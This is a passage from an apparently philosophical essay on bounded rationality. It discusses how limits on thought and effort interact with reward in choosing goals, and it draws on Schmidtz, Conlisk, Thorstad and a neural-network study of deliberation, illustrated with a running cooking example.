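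Limits can then settle what this wish leaves open. Schmidtz argues that if no career stands out, further indecision eventually does too much harm, and it is rational to pick one and try to grow into it. The cook could do the same with three equally appealing dishes.

Effort can also be part of what makes a goal worth having. Schmidtz gives the example of people who build model ships, who want a beautiful ship but would have no point in building it if it took only a moment to assemble. The best goals are hard enough to be absorbing without being overwhelming. An account that always subtracts effort from a goal's value will therefore misdescribe some of the goals people choose most freely. If the cook wants an absorbing evening, the difficulty of the noodles is partly a reason to make them.

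### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

Even with a source of worth, an account based on limits faces a problem about thinking itself. The economist Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, states it as follows. Call the original decision problem P. It asks which choice brings the highest payoff, and ignores the effort of working that out. A second problem, F(P), takes this effort into account. It asks for the amount of thinking, T, that maximises

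expected payoff after T units of thinking − C × T,

where C is the cost of each unit. But solving F(P) takes thought as well. Including that effort gives a third problem, F(F(P)), then a fourth, and so on.

Suppose T hours of planning add 4√T points to the cook's dinner, and each hour takes effort worth 2 points. The cook's net gain is 1.5 points from a quarter of an hour of planning, 2 points from one hour, and nothing from four hours. One hour is best, but if discovering this takes effort worth 3 points, the cook ends up a point worse off than if they had just made the risotto. To avoid that loss, the cook would first have to work out whether the question was worth investigating.

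Conlisk sees no reason to expect such a series to settle on an answer. A person who can't solve the first problem is unlikely to solve the second, which is often more complicated. Conlisk concludes that something other than optimisation, such as learning, must end the series, and suggests that in practice researchers should model only the first two problems.

People can learn from experience how much to think, instead of working it out each time. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this while choosing between two or three snacks. Each time the network considered a snack, it got a rough indication of that snack's value. Training rewarded it for choosing good snacks and penalized it slightly each time it considered one, with a larger penalty for switching to another. The researchers then fixed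 the network's connections, so its general way of deliberating could no longer change, but it could still decide at each step whether to keep considering snacks or choose one.

The network behaved much like people whose eye movements researchers had recorded. It tended to return to snacks it had considered less, and when there were three, it attended less and less to the worst one. It didn't have to work out how to deliberate each time, because it had gradually learned this in training, over many earlier choices.

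A person might instead use a fixed stopping rule and stop as soon as the best plan so far is good enough, as *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) objects that this rule alone doesn't end the series of decisions, because someone still has to decide what counts as good enough and which options to consider first. But a person could get these settings from habit. In the model of *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference*, an agent learns default behaviour for each kind of situation, and then only has to recognise which kind it is in.

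Thorstad answers that choosing an action and choosing how to deliberate are separate problems, and that each can have a best answer even if nobody has solved them all together. People may face only the first few problems in the series, because they cannot act on the others. Because the problems are separate, someone can deliberate in the best way available to them and still make a bad choice, as when a cook sensibly spends five minutes deciding and misses the better dish.

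These replies save the account if it doesn't require people to calculate the best amount of thinking, but they work less well for novel goals. Conlisk notes that a learned amount of thinking will approach the best amount only under delicate conditions. The person must face a long series of problems for which the same amount is best, and must actually learn what it is. A cook who plans dinner every week may meet these conditions, but a teenager choosing a first career does not. People can apply lessons from similar decisions, but those lessons help less when the goal is more unusual.

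The series of problems doesn't favor theories of reward, since working out which goal brings the most reward also takes thought. But the solution does depend on some form of value. Chen and colleagues' network could learn when to stop thinking only because its training reward included the value of the snack as well as a penalty for considering it. If the reward had included only the penalty, the network would have learned to think as little as the task allowed.

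### When any choice can look efficient

A critic can grant all this and still doubt that the account explains anything:

1. For any goal a person chooses, some assumed cost of thinking would make it the best choice.
2. Nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly.
3. Therefore the account fits every choice, and no choice could count against it.

The first premise is correct. Suppose the cook keeps making risotto, which rates 10. Noodles might rate 13 but take 5 points' worth of effort to work out, or they might rate 8 and take no effort. Either way they are worth 8 overall, so we can't tell from the cook's choice which is true.

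The second premise doesn't support the conclusion, because researchers can change the cost without observing it directly. Suppose a reliable recipe removes the effort. The noodles are then worth 13 in the first case, so the cook should switch, but still only 8 in the second. Researchers can also look for signs of thinking. Chen and colleagues treat eye movements as a sign of which option a person is considering, partly because people show similar patterns when they look at the places where the items had been.

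The test is fair only if the recipe changes nothing but the effort. If the cook enjoys working out how to make a dish, as Schmidtz's shipbuilders enjoy assembling their ships, the recipe may make the project less enjoyable, and the cook may stay with risotto even though effort was the obstacle.

Theories of reward can be just as hard to test. Conlisk describes an economic model of health whose creator said that versions of it could account for any correlation between two variables. Conlisk writes of economists who adjust people's assumed wants to fit the data, "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye." For theories of limits, Conlisk suggests that departures from the ideal choice should vary systematically with the cost of deliberation. Lieder and Griffiths similarly ask researchers to specify a mind's limits precisely, because infinitely many mechanisms fit a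 vague statement that people have limits.

Under these rules the account can fail, as it did for the employees who chose their targets no better when the prizes were larger.

### Three ways to combine limits and reward

The arguments bear differently on three positions:

| Position | What makes a goal worth having | What limits do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits replace reward | Nothing except saving effort | Determine the whole choice | The agent has no reason to do anything |
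| Limits filter goals that reward values | Values the agent already has | Determine which goals it considers, can reach and finds worth the effort | Where the values come from |
| Evolved reward compensates for limits | Inherited rewards | Determined which rewards helped earlier generations | How people adjust when their limits change |

The first position fails because it leaves out value, and ShapeWorld doesn't solve that problem. The position also predicts that two dishes requiring equal effort are equally attractive, however different they taste.

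The other two positions are compatible, because one describes how people use their values and the other describes how they got them. They conflict only over whether people also weigh their present limits when they choose. Schmidtz's version of the evolutionary argument is that an organism whose only instinct was to replicate would leave fewer descendants than one that also wanted to eat, have sex and survive.

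Neither position requires a reward function in the strict sense, which assigns a single number to every outcome. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people's values come from many partly independent mechanisms, each of which evaluates a different aspect of a situation. A person imagines possible futures and adopts as a goal one that scores well on these values, seems reachable and has not yet happened. The mechanisms can give conflicting evaluations, and a person may have no fixed way of combining them. Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory requires even less. A cook who knows that noodles, dumplings and curry would all please the guests, but not by how much, can still choose the one that takes the least thought.
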